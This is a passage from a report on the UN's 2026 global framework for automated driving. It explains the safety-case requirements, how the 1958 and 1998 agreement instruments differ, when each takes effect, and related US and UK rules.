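On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global framework for automated driving. Manufacturers must show in a documented safety case that the system presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must monitor the vehicles after release. Because the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the quality of the review matters a great deal.

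The framework consists of two legal instruments with the same technical rules, which has caused some confusion:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| UN document | ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 | ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 |
| Underlying agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor designated in each country |
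| Other members must recognise an approval | Yes | No |
| Start | About 30 January 2027, unless too many members object | When each country adopts it |

The UN Regulation is due to take effect in January 2027, the date a UN official gave AFP for the new rules, as reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, have objected, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. Two other reports gave earlier dates for the rules. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July.

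The Global Technical Regulation has no common starting date. The vote established it, but each country then decides whether to incorporate all or part of it into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the group of countries that make this choice. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving.

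Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell an approved vehicle in the other member countries without further checks. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. One careless review could therefore put a car on the roads of dozens of countries. The forum's working party has been drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide, which should make reviews more consistent.

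The braking car in this report's example would not need such an approval, because the framework excludes systems that only assist a human driver. The framework would apply if the carmaker used the same camera model in a self-driving car.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists many topics the case must address but does not set a minimum level of performance on the road. An assessor can use the lists to look for omissions, much as Wagner uses a reference case.

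In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and at that time planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

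The British and UN benchmarks are nearly the same, and both are hard to quantify. A car that merely has a better crash rate than average, as in Waymo's comparison, has not met either benchmark. A reviewer should ask how the developer estimated the crash rate of a careful driver, and how much the conclusion would change if that rate were half as high.
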